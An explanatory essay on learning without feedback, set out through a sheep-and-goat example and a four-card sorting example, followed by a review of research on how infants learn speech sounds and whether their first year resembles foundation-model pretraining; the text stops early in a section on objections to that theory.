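# Learning without feedback, and whether it leads to unwanted generalisation

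## What counts as feedback, and the claim to be tested

In learning without feedback, the learner gets no outside information about whether its answers are right. Psychologists study it in infants, who learn a good deal about their surroundings before anyone can instruct them, and in adults who keep practising after the teacher has gone. Computer scientists study it because text, images and sound are plentiful, while correct answers to go with them are scarce and expensive. Both fields face the problem of generalisation, which is how a learner responds to cases it did not train on. A finite set of examples is consistent with many ways of responding to new cases, and a learner without feedback has to settle on one by itself.

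Researchers disagree about whether infants learn without feedback or receive supervision in a less obvious form. A related worry is that a machine trained with no signal about its task may generalise in ways its designers do not want. "Supervision" and "feedback" have several meanings in both debates, so the definitions matter.

### Telling sheep from goats

*Demystifying unsupervised learning* (Bröker, Holt and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a child learning to tell sheep from goats. Most non-experts go by woolliness, which is unreliable because some goats are woolly. The tail is a better guide, since goats point theirs upward and sheep cannot.

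In **supervised learning**, the right answer comes with each example. For instance, a parent points at every animal and names it, or the child guesses and the parent says "right" or "wrong". Machine-learning researchers usually use the term to mean naming, while psychologists usually use it to mean correcting.

In **unsupervised learning**, the child is alone with the animals and can learn only from how they look and sound. The child might still group similar animals together.

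**Semi-supervised learning** mixes the two. The parent names three animals on the first visit, and the child then sees hundreds that nobody names. *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (2026), a comparison of children with neural networks, treats this mixture as close to how people usually learn categories.

**Self-supervised learning** needs a slightly odder scene. A fence hides the back half of each animal. The child looks at the front, predicts the back, then walks round to check. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, write the general scheme with a "task generator" G, which takes a raw sample x and splits it into an input and a target:

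(input, target) = G(x)

Training then searches for the parameters θ of a model f that make the average loss L as small as possible, where the loss is a number that measures how badly the model's output matches the target:

θ* = arg min E[ L( f_θ(input), target ) ]

In the child's case, G is the fence, which someone has to put up. Dupoux and colleagues say one limit of the method is that both G and the supply of data typically require considerable human expertise.

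In **reinforcement learning** the learner acts and collects rewards. Suppose the child herds the animals into two pens and gets a treat at dusk if the pens are right. The quantity to maximise is the expected sum of rewards over time,

J = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where r is the reward for taking action a in situation s at time t, and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. The treat concerns exactly the task the parent cares about, but it carries little detail. A child who goes without one does not learn which goat was in the wrong pen.

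### Errors without a task

These definitions combine three questions: whether the environment supplies labels, whether the learner's mechanism uses errors, and whether any signal concerns the task somebody cares about. A few more examples from the farm show that the answers can vary separately.

| What happens | Labels from the environment? | Learning from errors? | Signal about sheep versus goats? |
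|---|---|---|---|
| A parent names each animal and the child corrects its own guess | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A parent names each animal and the child links name to sight, without guessing | Yes | No | Yes |
| A parent names each animal's owner and the child corrects its own guess | Yes | Yes | No |
| The child predicts the half behind the fence | No | Yes | No |
| The child groups animals by overall likeness | No | No | No |
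| The child gets a treat when the pens are right | No | Yes | Yes |

An error signal is the difference between what a learner predicted and what happened. From here on, "feedback" means a task signal, which is information from outside the learner about whether its output is what the task calls for. The child at the fence gets plenty of error signals. It may learn about tails from them, because tails are among the things it has to predict. But it learns about mud, size and coat colour in the same way, and none of the error signals marks the tail as the feature that separates sheep from goats.

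Next-word prediction, the first stage in building a large language model, works the same way. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually follows. Suppose the text is "the animal by the gate was a", and the model gives "sheep" a probability of 0.6 and "goat" 0.3. The loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, if the next word is "sheep", and about 1.20 if it is "goat". The model therefore gets a precise error at every word, but that error measures agreement with the writer. If the writer mistook a woolly goat for a sheep, the model gets a lower loss by repeating the mistake, because the loss depends on what the writer wrote and not on the real animal.

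Authors who agree on this procedure still classify it differently. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, calls it supervised learning "in the straightforward sense", because the text supplies a correct answer for each guess, even though no human annotator wrote it down. Frost, Bogaerts and colleagues, in *Statistical Learning Subserves a Higher Purpose*, call it arguably a form of unsupervised learning, with the next word as indirect feedback on the prediction. Both descriptions are defensible because each refers to a different column of the table. The next word is a task signal if the task is to predict text, but only an error signal if the task is to give true or helpful answers. In that case, developers have to add the task signal later, for instance by collecting people's judgements of the model's replies.

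Hernandez-Garcia (2020), in *Rethinking supervised learning*, would drop the distinctions between types of supervision. On this view, "self-", "semi-" and "un-" supervised learning are mostly brand names, and "purely unsupervised learning is an illusion", because every method relies on prior knowledge. Clustering, for example, assumes that nearby points belong together. Every method does rely on such assumptions, but calling them all "supervision" leaves no separate word for the feedback a child stops getting when the parent leaves.

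Lao (2026), in *Position*, makes a narrower version of the complaint that is harder to set aside, arguing that human intentions shape image models even when nobody labels the images. Photographers centre the object they care about, and dataset builders keep the pictures that look like good examples. Engineers then choose which changes to an image the model should ignore. Training a model to treat an image and its mirror image as equivalent is sensible for recognising objects in general but harmful for road signs, where flipping can reverse the meaning. An engineer who turns flipping off for road signs gives the model some information about the task before training starts. So a learner that receives no feedback can still be guided towards the intended task from the start.

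### Four cards

A small example shows what is missing without feedback. Four cards show a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. Someone is told to sort them into two equal groups.

Four cards can be split into two pairs in exactly three ways. Here, one split is by colour, another is by shape, and the third pairs the red circle with the blue square and the red square with the blue circle. The third split looks perverse, but it divides the cards just as equally.

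Nothing in the cards favours colour over shape. Suppose we swap the two attributes, so that "red" becomes "circle", "blue" becomes "square", and vice versa. The red square becomes a blue circle, the blue circle becomes a red square, and the other two cards stay as they were, so we still have the same four cards. Adding a thousand more cards in the same proportions would not break this symmetry. A learner that sorts by colour must therefore have treated colour differently from shape before it saw any cards. Perhaps its eyes or sensors register colour more strongly. A feature's salience is how prominent it is to a given learner, whether or not it matters for the task.

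A teacher can settle the question by saying that the red circle and the red square belong together, because only the colour split fits that. But a teacher can also say something true that leaves the question open. Saying that the red circle and the blue square belong apart rules out only the perverse split. The colour and shape splits both remain possible, and they put the red square in different groups.

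So labels do not always solve the problem. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the same problem in labelled training sets where colour, shape and size coincide perfectly. Any of the three could be the intended cue, so whoever sets the test can make the model fail by choosing one it did not learn. The proposed remedy is more information about the task. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) makes "underspecification" measurable by defining it through the number of ways to fit the training data that give different predictions on data of another kind. In the card example, there are still two such ways after the teacher's unhelpful remark.

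Real data are seldom so symmetrical. If sheep look more like other sheep than like goats, a child who groups by likeness will separate them correctly without help. Bröker and colleagues add that the two kinds must be distinct in the learner's own sense of what resembles what, not just in the experimenter's measurements. Representation-to-task alignment is their term for the match between the learner's sense of similarity and the grouping the task requires. If two children look at the same field of sheep and goats, the one who notices tails has good alignment with the task of telling them apart, while the one who notices wool has poor alignment.

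### The argument

The claim about machines can now be put in three steps.

1. The data fit several ways of carrying on.
2. Without a task signal, the learner's biases and what is salient to it decide among them.
3. Nothing ensures that the result is the one the designer meant.

The conclusion is that a learner trained without a task signal may generalise in an unwanted way. "Unwanted generalisation" means a consistent way of handling new cases that fits the training data but not what the teacher or designer intended, so scattered mistakes do not count. For example, a child who calls every woolly animal a sheep has learned a wrong rule.

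The first step is an old point about induction, which *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) puts in its strongest form: infinitely many patterns fit any data. The second step is that every prediction about new cases depends on structural assumptions, known as inductive bias, because, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) observes, deductive logic forces no relationship between cases a learner has seen and cases it has not. The no-free-lunch theorem, which Hernandez-Garcia cites, states this formally: averaged over all possible data distributions, no learning algorithm classifies unseen points better than any other. The theorem has little practical force, partly because the average includes many distributions with no regularity worth learning, while real learners face one world and bring assumptions to it.

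Supervised learners also depend on their biases, but missing feedback still matters because feedback rules out candidates. When a label is useful, the learner's bias only determines which of the remaining candidates it picks, whereas without feedback the bias determines the whole choice. The two cases therefore differ in degree, and only experiments can show how large the difference is in practice.

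Step 3 is the most open to dispute. A designer who knows the task can choose data and training methods whose biases suit it, and this often works. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) found that image models trained without labels form broad clusters that agree modestly with human categories. But Lao reports that DINO, a family of self-supervised image models, improved with more training pictures of single, centred objects and got worse when the extra pictures were more general scenes. Lao interprets this as a mismatch between the data and an objective that relies on each picture having one main object. The models were tested on ImageNet, which also consists largely of object-centred pictures, so some of the drop may reflect a difference between the training and test images. Either way, the good results depended on people fitting the data, method and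 test to one another.

This is why the conclusion is worded with "may" and not "will". Feedback is unnecessary when the learner's biases happen to agree with the task, but when they don't, practice without correction can make things worse, because people tend to learn from their own guesses as if someone had confirmed them.

One example is enough to prove that something may happen, so it is more useful to ask how often it happens and under what conditions. Good evidence for the claim would be a learner that follows an identifiable but unintended rule on new cases, when that rule fits the training data about as well as the intended one. Adding a task signal should also make the learner switch to the intended rule. If it doesn't, the cause might be the data or the architecture.

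The claim would be weakened if learners without feedback reliably reached the intended grouping even on tasks where the most salient feature is the wrong one. It would also be weakened if learners with full feedback went wrong just as often, because missing feedback would then explain little. Published successes may overstate how well learners do without feedback. Bröker and colleagues point out that people preparing unlabelled data routinely remove the difficult items, which makes the classes more distinct, so a model that succeeds on such data has had some help from someone who knew the answer. They also suspect that researchers under-report cases where unlabelled data made a system worse.

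### Why infants come into it

People usually cite infants as evidence that learning without feedback works. Meta AI's *Self supervised learning the dark matter of intelligence* says that babies learn how the world works "largely by observation", and suggests that machines might do the same. Dupoux and colleagues give the example of faces. At six months, infants can tell individual monkeys apart as well as individual humans. By nine months they have specialised in human faces and lost their sensitivity to monkey faces, apparently through exposure alone. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning whom Rothschild quotes, goes further. He points out that squirrels don't go to school, and says that "supervised learning is not something that happens in nature".

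Rothschild concedes that there are no labelled training sets in nature but replies that the next moment of experience can serve as the label for the last prediction. That would give infants an error signal but no task signal, for the same reason that the next word gives a language model no task signal.

Others dispute the premise. Hernandez-Garcia notes that parents name the things they point at, and counts evolution as a kind of earlier training supervised by natural selection. Naming is a task signal in the sense used here, but evolution is better regarded as the source of the infant's biases, because it gives the individual child no information about the animal in front of it. McMurray (2023), in *The acquisition of speech categories*, argues that learning from errors is possible in an environment without labels, and that older infants have access to several kinds of implicit supervision.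 These are ordinary features of a situation that serve as labels although nobody offers them as such, like the object in view when a child hears a word. Infants may produce some of this supervision themselves. Frost and colleagues describe how a baby's handling of a toy, and where it directs its attention, can change what nearby adults talk about.

If infants do receive disguised supervision, their success is not evidence that a learner can manage without it. This removes the best-known counterexample to the claim about machines but does not prove the claim. If infants really do lack feedback, their success shows that a learner's biases can match what its community wants it to learn. Infants' biases were shaped by a long evolutionary history, and a machine would have to acquire them some other way.

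## How infants learn the sounds of their language

Learning speech sounds is one of the best-studied cases of learning that appears to need no feedback. Languages divide the range of possible sounds differently. English has separate categories for [r] and [l], as in "rock" and "lock", while Japanese has a single category in much the same range. English also separates /b/ from /p/, partly by voice onset time, the delay between when the lips open and when voicing starts. *Longitudinal Changes in the Structure of Speech Categorization Across School Age Years* gives typical American values of about 10 milliseconds for /b/ and 50 for /p/. The two Spanish categories centre on −60 and 10 milliseconds (a negative value means that voicing starts first), and Thai has three categories.

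Babies' hearing adapts to the sounds of their language, though nobody can explain those sounds to them. Infants generally get worse at distinguishing foreign vowels by six to eight months and foreign consonants by ten to twelve months, while they get better at distinguishing native sounds. Feldman, Goldwater and colleagues point out in *Do Infants Really Learn Phonetic Categories?* (2021) that researchers usually explain these changes by saying that infants have learned phonetic categories, which are groups of sounds that correspond roughly to the consonants and vowels of the language. It is less certain than it once seemed that infants have these categories by their first birthday, or that they would have learned them without help.

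### The textbook view

Linguists find the sound categories of a language by looking for minimal pairs, which are words that differ in a single sound, such as "pig" and "big". A child could in principle do the same, because if the two words mean different things, the difference between /p/ and /b/ must matter. But Johnson and White (2025), in *Advancements in phonetics in the 21st century*, explain that infants understand some words at six months, but probably too few minimal pairs to explain the changes in perception already under way.

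According to the textbook account, called distributional learning, infants track how often they hear each kind of sound and treat each cluster of frequent sounds as a category, without needing to know any words. English speakers produce many syllables with a voice onset time near 10 milliseconds and many near 50, but fewer in between, so a graph of the frequencies has two peaks. If a language didn't use this difference, the graph would have one peak.

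Maye, Werker and Gerken tested this idea in 2002 on infants aged six and eight months. They used a series of syllables running from [d] to a [t] without the puff of air that usually follows it in English. English never uses this difference to distinguish words. Young infants can hear it, although adults find it hard to.

Every infant heard the same syllables, but one group heard a two-peaked distribution and the other a one-peaked distribution. With eight steps and sixteen syllables, for example, the two schedules could look like this:

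| Step from [d] to [t] | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times heard, one peak | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Times heard, two peaks | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Infants who had heard two peaks were then better at telling the end points apart. Both groups heard the end points equally often, so the advantage could not come from more exposure to them.

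Since young infants can already hear this difference, the one-peaked group had probably lost some sensitivity, and the two-peaked group may have learned nothing new. But in 2008 Maye, Weiss and Aslin found that two peaks could also improve infants' discrimination of a harder contrast. Evidence from outside the laboratory also supports learning from distributions. According to *How Do Infants Become Experts at Native-Speech Perception?* (2012), infants' perception becomes language-specific earlier for contrasts that involve frequently heard categories. However, Johnson and White cite a 2018 meta-analysis that cast doubt on how robustly infants learn from distributions, even when the distributions are clear.

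### Finding categories in unlabelled sounds

An infant hears one syllable at a time and does not know how many sound categories its language has. In *Statistical learning of phonetic categories*, McMurray, Aslin and Toscano (2009) tested whether a computer model could learn under these conditions. Their mixture-of-Gaussians model represents each category as a bell curve with a centre, a width and a frequency.

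1. The model starts with many more categories than it needs.
2. It receives a sound x and calculates the probability that each category c produced it.
3. It adjusts the centre and width of each category to fit the sound better, with larger adjustments for more probable categories.
4. It updates the frequencies, drops any category that has become too rare, and moves on to the next sound.

The calculation in step 2 uses Bayes' rule:

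p(c | x) = p(x | c) p(c) / Σ p(x | c′) p(c′)

Here p(x | c) is the height of the category's curve at x, p(c) is the category's frequency, and the sum runs over all the categories.

Suppose that two equally frequent categories have their centres at 10 and 50 milliseconds, each with a standard deviation of 10, and the next sound measures 25 milliseconds. The rule gives a probability of 0.88 that it came from the first category and 0.12 that it came from the second. If the model moves each centre towards the sound by a tenth of the distance between them, multiplied by that category's probability, the first centre goes from 10 to about 11.3 and the second from 50 to about 49.7. After many sounds, the curves can settle over the peaks even though none of the sounds was labelled.

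McMurray and colleagues found that with this kind of statistical learning, the model learned the right categories only after they added competition between categories. One way to add it is to let only the most probable category gain frequency from each sound. For example, suppose two categories have settled on the same peak. One has its centre at 9 milliseconds and a frequency of 0.4, and the other has its centre at 11 and a frequency of 0.6. If both gain frequency from every sound, both can remain, and the model has two categories for /b/. If only the more probable one gains, the larger category gains from every sound above about −10 milliseconds. That is nearly all of them, so the smaller category gradually disappears.

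Competition biases the model towards fewer categories, which lets it choose among several descriptions that fit the sounds about equally well. This is not feedback, because it gives the model no information from outside. The model therefore needed the right bias but no supervision.

The simulations also make experiments on infants harder to interpret. In the successful models, parts of the range between categories belonged to no category. Samuelson (2009), in *A core principle of studying language acquisition*, notes that a learner could therefore tell two sounds apart because it had a category for only one of them. An infant who passes a discrimination test may not have both categories.

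### McMurray's challenge

McMurray later made a much broader case against the textbook view, with five arguments:

1. The statistics of speech, including speech to infants, may be insufficient for unsupervised learning.
2. The evidence that infants have speech categories depends on doubtful assumptions about the tests.
3. An environment without labels does not rule out error-driven learning.
4. Older infants have access to several kinds of implicit supervision.
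5. Speech categories continue to develop through adolescence.

Real sound categories overlap, which makes them harder to learn from statistics. When two equally common bell curves of the same width have means less than two standard deviations apart, their sum has only one peak. A learner who treats each peak as a category will then find one category where the language has two.

In *A role for the developing lexicon in phonetic category acquisition*, Feldman, Griffiths and colleagues (2013) measured how much this matters for English vowels. They described each vowel by its first two formants, resonances of the vocal tract. They generated 20,000 examples of twelve vowels from measurements of real speakers and gave them, without labels, to two models. One was a mixture model that learned from one sound at a time. The other was an infinite mixture model, which could add as many categories as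 it needed but was biased towards fewer.

| Model | Categories found, men, women and children | Categories found, men only |
|---|---|---|
| One sound at a time | 6 | 8 |
| Infinite mixture | 10 | 11 |
| Correct answer | 12 | 12 |

The infinite mixture model came closer to the right number of categories, but it did not sort the vowels any more accurately, because some of its categories cut across the real ones. One long diagonal category corresponded to no English vowel. Feldman and colleagues warn that their artificial data may have been too poor for anyone to learn from. They left out vowel length, for example, which would have helped to separate some categories. But they also left out the effects of neighbouring consonants, which make real vowels more variable.

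Swingley and Alarcon (2018), in *Lexical Learning May Contribute to Phonetic Learning in Infants*, measured 2,190 vowels from about an hour of a Spanish mother talking to her daughter. Spanish has only five vowels, which should make the categories easier to find, but the vowels overlapped substantially. When an algorithm grouped them by similarity, the groups bore little relation to the true categories, and removing a random 0.5% of the vowels could change the groups considerably.

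Parents do not reliably solve the problem by speaking more clearly. Johnson and White report that the centres of some categories are further apart in speech to infants, but the sounds also vary more, so the categories can overlap more. In Japanese and Dutch, where some vowels differ in length, the distribution of lengths does not have two peaks. The special way of talking to infants is also not universal, so it cannot be essential.

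In a habituation test, infants hear one kind of sound until they lose interest, and the experimenter then measures whether a new sound revives their attention. Feldman and colleagues argue in their 2021 paper that infants can pass the test by noticing that the new sound is unusual, without knowing any categories.

In the other main test, infants learn to turn their heads when a sound changes, and a toy lights up if they turn at the right time. Infants trained on one speaker's voice can still do this with new speakers. This seems to be strong evidence that they have a category for the sound, but they may have learned it during the experiment, because the toy gives them feedback on which differences matter. The psychologist Patricia Kuhl observed that infants at first also turned for irrelevant changes, such as a new voice or pitch, and did so less as the session went on.

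Feldman and colleagues review studies in which children label sounds along a scale from one category to another. The boundary between the labels becomes steeper between the ages of three and seven, and some studies still find differences between six- or seven-year-olds and adults. Children may partly be getting better at the task, but the rate of change depends on which sounds and acoustic cues the experimenters test, so they are probably also learning about the categories. *Longitudinal Changes in the Structure of Speech Categorization Across School Age Years* found that children become more consistent during the school years but also more gradient, meaning more sensitive to small differences between sounds. This does not fit easily with the idea that boundaries simply sharpen, though inconsistent answers can also produce a shallow boundary. Much of the learning seems to happen when children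 already know thousands of words.

### Errors without labels

According to the textbook view, infants must learn the sounds of their language by tracking statistics, because nobody labels the sounds for them. McMurray objects that infants could also learn from errors. An infant could predict the next moment of speech and then hear whether the prediction was right.

Some speech technology systems work this way. One kind predicts missing or upcoming stretches of speech and learns from the difference between its prediction and the actual speech. Another compresses a sound into an internal code and learns by trying to reconstruct the original from that code. Feldman and colleagues consider both plausible as models of general mental processes, since people also anticipate events and store memories of them.

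Error-driven learning and statistical tracking can have different results. Suppose a learner uses cues to predict an outcome, and changes the strength V of each cue by

ΔV = α(λ − ΣV)

where α is the learning rate, λ is 1 if the outcome occurs, and ΣV is the combined prediction from all the cues present. If pitch always predicts the outcome, its strength rises towards 1. Now a second cue, such as vowel length, starts to appear along with pitch. The combined prediction is already 1, so the error is zero and the learner learns nothing about length. Psychologists call this blocking. A learner who merely counted how often things occur together would connect length with the outcome as well.

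Nixon (2020), in *Of mice and men*, used an artificial language to test for blocking in the learning of speech sounds. Knowledge of one informative cue blocked learning of another, which supports an error-driven mechanism. However, the learners were predicting meanings, so the experiment does not show that infants learn this way from sound alone.

Learning from errors does not guarantee learning the right thing either. Once a learner has an adequate cue, blocking can keep it from learning a better one. An infant's errors are also about the speaker's voice and mood as much as the consonants, just as the errors at the fence are about mud as much as tails.

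Research on adults shows how exposure alone can go wrong. Japanese adults have great difficulty with English [r] and [l], and *How may the basal ganglia contribute to auditory categorization and speech perception?* (Lim, Fiez and Holt, 2014) reports that passive listening does not solve the problem. One explanation, from McClelland and colleagues, is that both English sounds are similar enough to the single Japanese category to activate it, so hearing either sound strengthens that category.

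This is close to unwanted generalisation as the previous section defined it. The listener applies a consistent rule to new sounds, but the rule comes from another language. Training with feedback after each answer works better, as we would expect if the missing task signal were part of the cause. But the gains are modest even after weeks of practice, so feedback does not easily undo a strong bias. Exaggerating the difference between the two sounds can also help, because the listener then hears them as distinct from the start.

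### Words and objects as labels

Infants begin to pick out words from speech at about the same time as they adapt to its sounds. Words can help them learn the sounds even if they do not know what the words mean. Suppose two vowels overlap in sound, but one occurs in "milk" and the other in "game". The consonants make the words easy to tell apart. If an infant notices that the vowel in "milk" always comes from one part of the range and the vowel in "game" from another, the infant has a reason to separate the two vowels.

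Feldman and colleagues built this idea into the 2013 model, which learns sound categories and words at the same time. Each word is a sequence of sound categories, and the model searches for the set of categories and words that best explains its input, with a bias towards few of each. Its estimates of the words affect its estimates of the sounds, and vice versa. The model separated overlapping English vowels much better than models that considered each sound by itself. However, as Swingley and Alarcon point out, it received its consonants as clean symbols from a dictionary, and its vowels did not vary with the surrounding consonants as real vowels do.

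Swingley and Alarcon tried the idea on their own Spanish data without those simplifications. For every word that the mother had used at least five times, they averaged the formants of each vowel, then grouped these averages instead of the individual vowels. The groups now matched the Spanish vowels much more closely. The group that contained most of the [a] vowels had 440 members, of which 325 were [a] and most of the rest were [o].

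The researchers had told the algorithm which word was which, information an infant would not have, so they made the words harder to identify. First they treated all vowels as the same when deciding what counted as one word. This merged *hija* (daughter) with *hijo* (son) and increased the confusion between [a] and [o]. They also ignored the difference between consonants such as [t] and [d], or between consonants made in different parts of the mouth. Grouping by word still worked better than grouping individual vowels.

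This is encouraging, but the data come from one mother, whose child, at nineteen months, was no longer an infant. The algorithm was also given the start and end of each word. It had only about 2,000 vowels, whereas an infant of six or eight months may have heard more than a thousand times as much speech. Swingley and Alarcon think it unlikely that more data would make the categories separate on their own, but they can't rule it out.

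An experiment by Feldman, Myers and colleagues (2013), which Swingley and Alarcon describe, gives direct evidence that infants can also use words in this way. Eight-month-olds heard made-up words whose final vowels were spread evenly between "ah" and "aw", with no peaks. Some infants heard "gutah" and "litaw" but never "gutaw" or "litah", so each part of the range went with its own word. The others heard every vowel in every word. After 128 words, only the first group responded differently to a string of alternating vowels than to a single repeated vowel. Distributional learning cannot explain this difference, because both groups heard the same distribution of vowels.

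Minimal pairs such as "seat" and "sit" can mislead infants who don't yet know what the words mean. To them, the pair looks like one word with a variable vowel, which is a reason to merge the two vowels. Once they learn the meanings, the pair becomes evidence that English has two different vowels, as it is for adults. This may be part of why categories sharpen so late.

Objects can provide some of that meaning. In 2009 Yeung and Werker tested English-learning nine-month-olds on two foreign consonants that infants of that age could not distinguish. The infants could tell the consonants apart after watching videos that paired each one with its own object, but not when the pairings were inconsistent. Other signals may help too, including a speaker's lip movements and gaze direction, and adults' responses to babbling.

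These studies involve two kinds of feedback. The objects in Yeung and Werker's experiment gave the learner outside information about which sounds to separate, so they served as a task signal. Word forms are different, because an infant has to work them out from the same stream of speech as the sounds. In the 2013 model, "feedback" from words to sounds goes from one of the learner's guesses to another, and no outside source confirms either. The model is still unsupervised, but it uses more of the structure in its input. Evidence for the role of word forms therefore counts against learning from isolated sounds but is compatible with learning without a task signal.

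### A perceptual space without categories

Feldman and colleagues suggest that infants may learn a perceptual space, a sense of how similar any two sounds are, rather than the categories assumed so far. Exposure to speech stretches this space in some directions and shrinks it in others. Children divide it into categories later, when they know more words.

Principal component analysis is a simple statistical method that can make sounds indistinguishable without sorting them into categories. It keeps the directions in which data vary most and discards the rest. Suppose every sound has two measurements, and in the speech around an infant the first ranges from 0 to 100 but the second only from 0 to 5. If the method keeps only the first, sounds at (60, 1) and (60, 4) end up at the same point, and an infant who processed speech this way would no longer be able to tell them apart.

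A method that keeps whatever varies most might keep the large differences between speakers' voices and lose a small difference that separates two words. Feldman and colleagues expect infants to learn more complicated transformations than this one, and mention methods based on prediction, reconstruction or repeated words. Each of these is biased towards keeping different information.

Their main evidence is that different signs of learning appear at different ages. If infants had categories, they should become especially good at hearing differences across a category boundary, as adults are. English-learning infants show this peak in discrimination as early as one month for consonants that differ in voice onset time. But chinchillas distinguish these consonants in a similar way, so the peak probably comes from the mammalian ear, and a meta-analysis found no evidence that it grows during the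 first year. Infants' overall ability to hear differences between native sounds and between foreign sounds, however, changes a great deal in that time.

This is hard to reconcile with the textbook view. Well-developed categories should sharpen the peaks, and it is hard to see how categories too vague to do that could reshape the rest of perception. Some evidence does fit the textbook view, though. One study of French-learning infants found a change between four and eight months in the direction that category learning predicts. English-learning six-month-olds are also worse at hearing differences near a typical [i] than near an unusual one, much as adults are.

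Schatz and colleagues tested the idea with a large simulation in 2021. They trained one mixture-of-Gaussians model on recordings of natural English speech and another on Japanese, with no fixed number of categories. The input was a series of short slices of sound, each described by its energy at different frequencies, with no markers for where words or consonants began. The English-trained model separated English [r] and [l] better than the Japanese-trained one, just as American infants do better than Japanese infants by the end of their first year.

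But the model had not learned [r] and [l] as categories. *Do Infants Really Learn Phonetic Categories?*, which Schatz co-wrote, reports that the model's units did not resemble phonetic categories at all. Units in models of this kind are usually much finer than that. A learner can therefore reproduce the behaviour that researchers took as evidence of phonetic categories without having any. *Generative Adversarial Phonology* mistakenly describes the same model as sorting sounds into phonemes.

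The result partly restores the case for distributional learning. The model learned from the statistics of sounds, much as Maye, Werker and Gerken had proposed, and it worked on realistic speech when it did not have to find phonetic categories. Matusevych and colleagues got comparable results from a neural network that learned to represent different recordings of the same word in similar ways, so the [r] and [l] test does not show whether infants use words to learn sounds.

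A perceptual space could also make categories easier to learn later. Speech technology systems that first learn from unlabelled recordings often become better at identifying consonants and vowels when they receive labels. If infants develop similarly, learning without feedback prepares them to identify consonants and vowels later with help.

### Telling the accounts apart

The accounts make different predictions about the first year:

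| Account | What a one-year-old has | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional learning of categories | Categories based on the statistics of sounds | Speech to infants contains separable clusters, and perception sharpens at category boundaries |
| Help from words and objects | Categories that depend partly on other knowledge | Infants who know more words separate overlapping sounds better, even if their parents speak no more clearly |
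| Perceptual space learning | A changed sense of similarity | Discrimination changes early, but category boundaries sharpen later |

The prediction about separable clusters has held up poorly. Johnson and White concluded in 2025 that tracking the statistics of individual sounds cannot by itself explain infants' phonetic learning. They favour accounts in which infants learn about sounds, words and speech rhythm together, and use the variation between speakers that earlier researchers treated as noise.

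Words probably help infants learn sounds, but it is not clear how much. Infants who discriminate native consonants well tend to have larger vocabularies later. Researchers usually conclude that discriminating sounds well makes words easier to learn, but Swingley and Alarcon note that learning words could also improve discrimination. Johnson and White say that the benefit of words still needs to be tested on a wider range of sounds, including the tones of languages like Mandarin. Like purely distributional models, models that use words perform better on tidy data than on natural speech.

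Perceptual space learning fits the timing best, but nobody had observed it directly in infants when Feldman and colleagues proposed it. The closest evidence came from adults who listened, without feedback, to artificial sounds in which two features always varied together. Afterwards, they could still distinguish sounds that followed this pattern but could no longer distinguish sounds that broke it.

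McMurray combines the accounts by suggesting that infants may first organise the auditory space, with true categories emerging later from a long series of developments. If so, infants learn a great deal about speech without a task signal, but they do not yet learn the categories described in the textbook view. A stronger test would be to train several kinds of model on the same natural recordings and compare their predictions with infants' performance on many contrasts. As of 2021, Feldman and colleagues knew of no model based on phonetic categories that had learned from continuous speech and correctly predicted how infants from different language backgrounds differ, which is only the first stage of such a test.

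## Whether babies learn passively in their first year

McMurray's suggestion that infants first organise what they hear, and form categories later, resembles a much broader theory about the first year of life. *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* (Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet, 2024) proposes that infants spend their helpless early months in something like pretraining, the first stage of building a large AI system. In this stage, engineers train a network on a huge amount of unlabelled data, usually by self-supervised learning. The result is a foundation model, which they can adapt to many specific tasks with far fewer examples than they would otherwise need. If the proposal is right, much of what babies learn in those months needs no task signal.

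### Why helplessness might be useful

Chickens and horses can walk on their first day, while human babies typically don't roll over until seven months or walk until a year. One traditional explanation is that upright walking limits the size of the pelvis, so babies, who have large heads, must be born while their brains are still immature.

Cusack and colleagues reply that newborns' brains are not especially immature. They cite a comparison of 271 events in brain development across 18 species of mammal, in which human birth comes relatively late, after most parts of the brain have produced their neurons and grown the long fibres that connect them. Brain scans also show that newborns' networks for hearing, sight and movement resemble those of adults. Babies can therefore take in a lot of information long before they can do much with it.

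The rest of the case works by elimination. Babies understand very few words before about eight months, so they can't rely on words to label most of what they see. They also have few ways to act, which limits what they can learn from rewards. But their senses give them plenty of material for self-supervised learning. Cusack and colleagues estimate that a baby sees a new object every ten seconds for ten hours a day, or 3,600 objects a day.

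In a neural network, an encoder turns each input into an embedding, a shorter list of numbers that keeps the most relevant features. Other parts of the network use the embedding to name the input or choose an action. According to the theory, infants develop the encoder first and connect it to naming and acting later. The delay could help because a large network can solve any single task in many ways, some of which depend on accidents of the training examples. In an example Cusack and colleagues give from simulated robots, a network that learns to walk from rewards alone needs complete retraining before it can do anything else, but one that first watches without acting can adapt to many kinds of movement.

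The theory predicts that brain systems for classifying things and choosing actions become involved only after the helpless period. It also predicts that infants' brain activity will at first resemble that of self-supervised networks, and later that of supervised ones. Finally, it predicts that babies will learn about the non-social world at least as quickly as about people.

Researchers can compare a brain with a network by measuring which pictures produce similar activity in each. Twelve categories make 66 pairs, and researchers check whether the pairs that produce similar activity in the brain also do so in the network. Cusack's laboratory has since made this comparison with two-month-olds. Trinity College Dublin's *I see a rubber duck* (2026) reports that the team recruited 130 of them and scanned their brains while they looked at pictures from twelve categories, such as cats, trees and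 shopping carts. The Transmitter's *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age* reports that pictures from the same category produced more similar activity than pictures from different categories, and that the patterns resembled those of two networks trained to classify objects.

This fits the theory, since two-month-olds cannot have used names to learn the categories. However, Nature Asia (2026) notes that the result does not show how much of this organisation comes from experience and how much is present at birth. The resemblance to networks that learned to classify objects also does not show that infants learn the way self-supervised networks do.

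### Four objections

Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu (2025) agreed in *‘Helpless’ infants are active, goal-directed agents* that infants learn from statistical regularities, but denied that this learning is at first disconnected from goals and actions.

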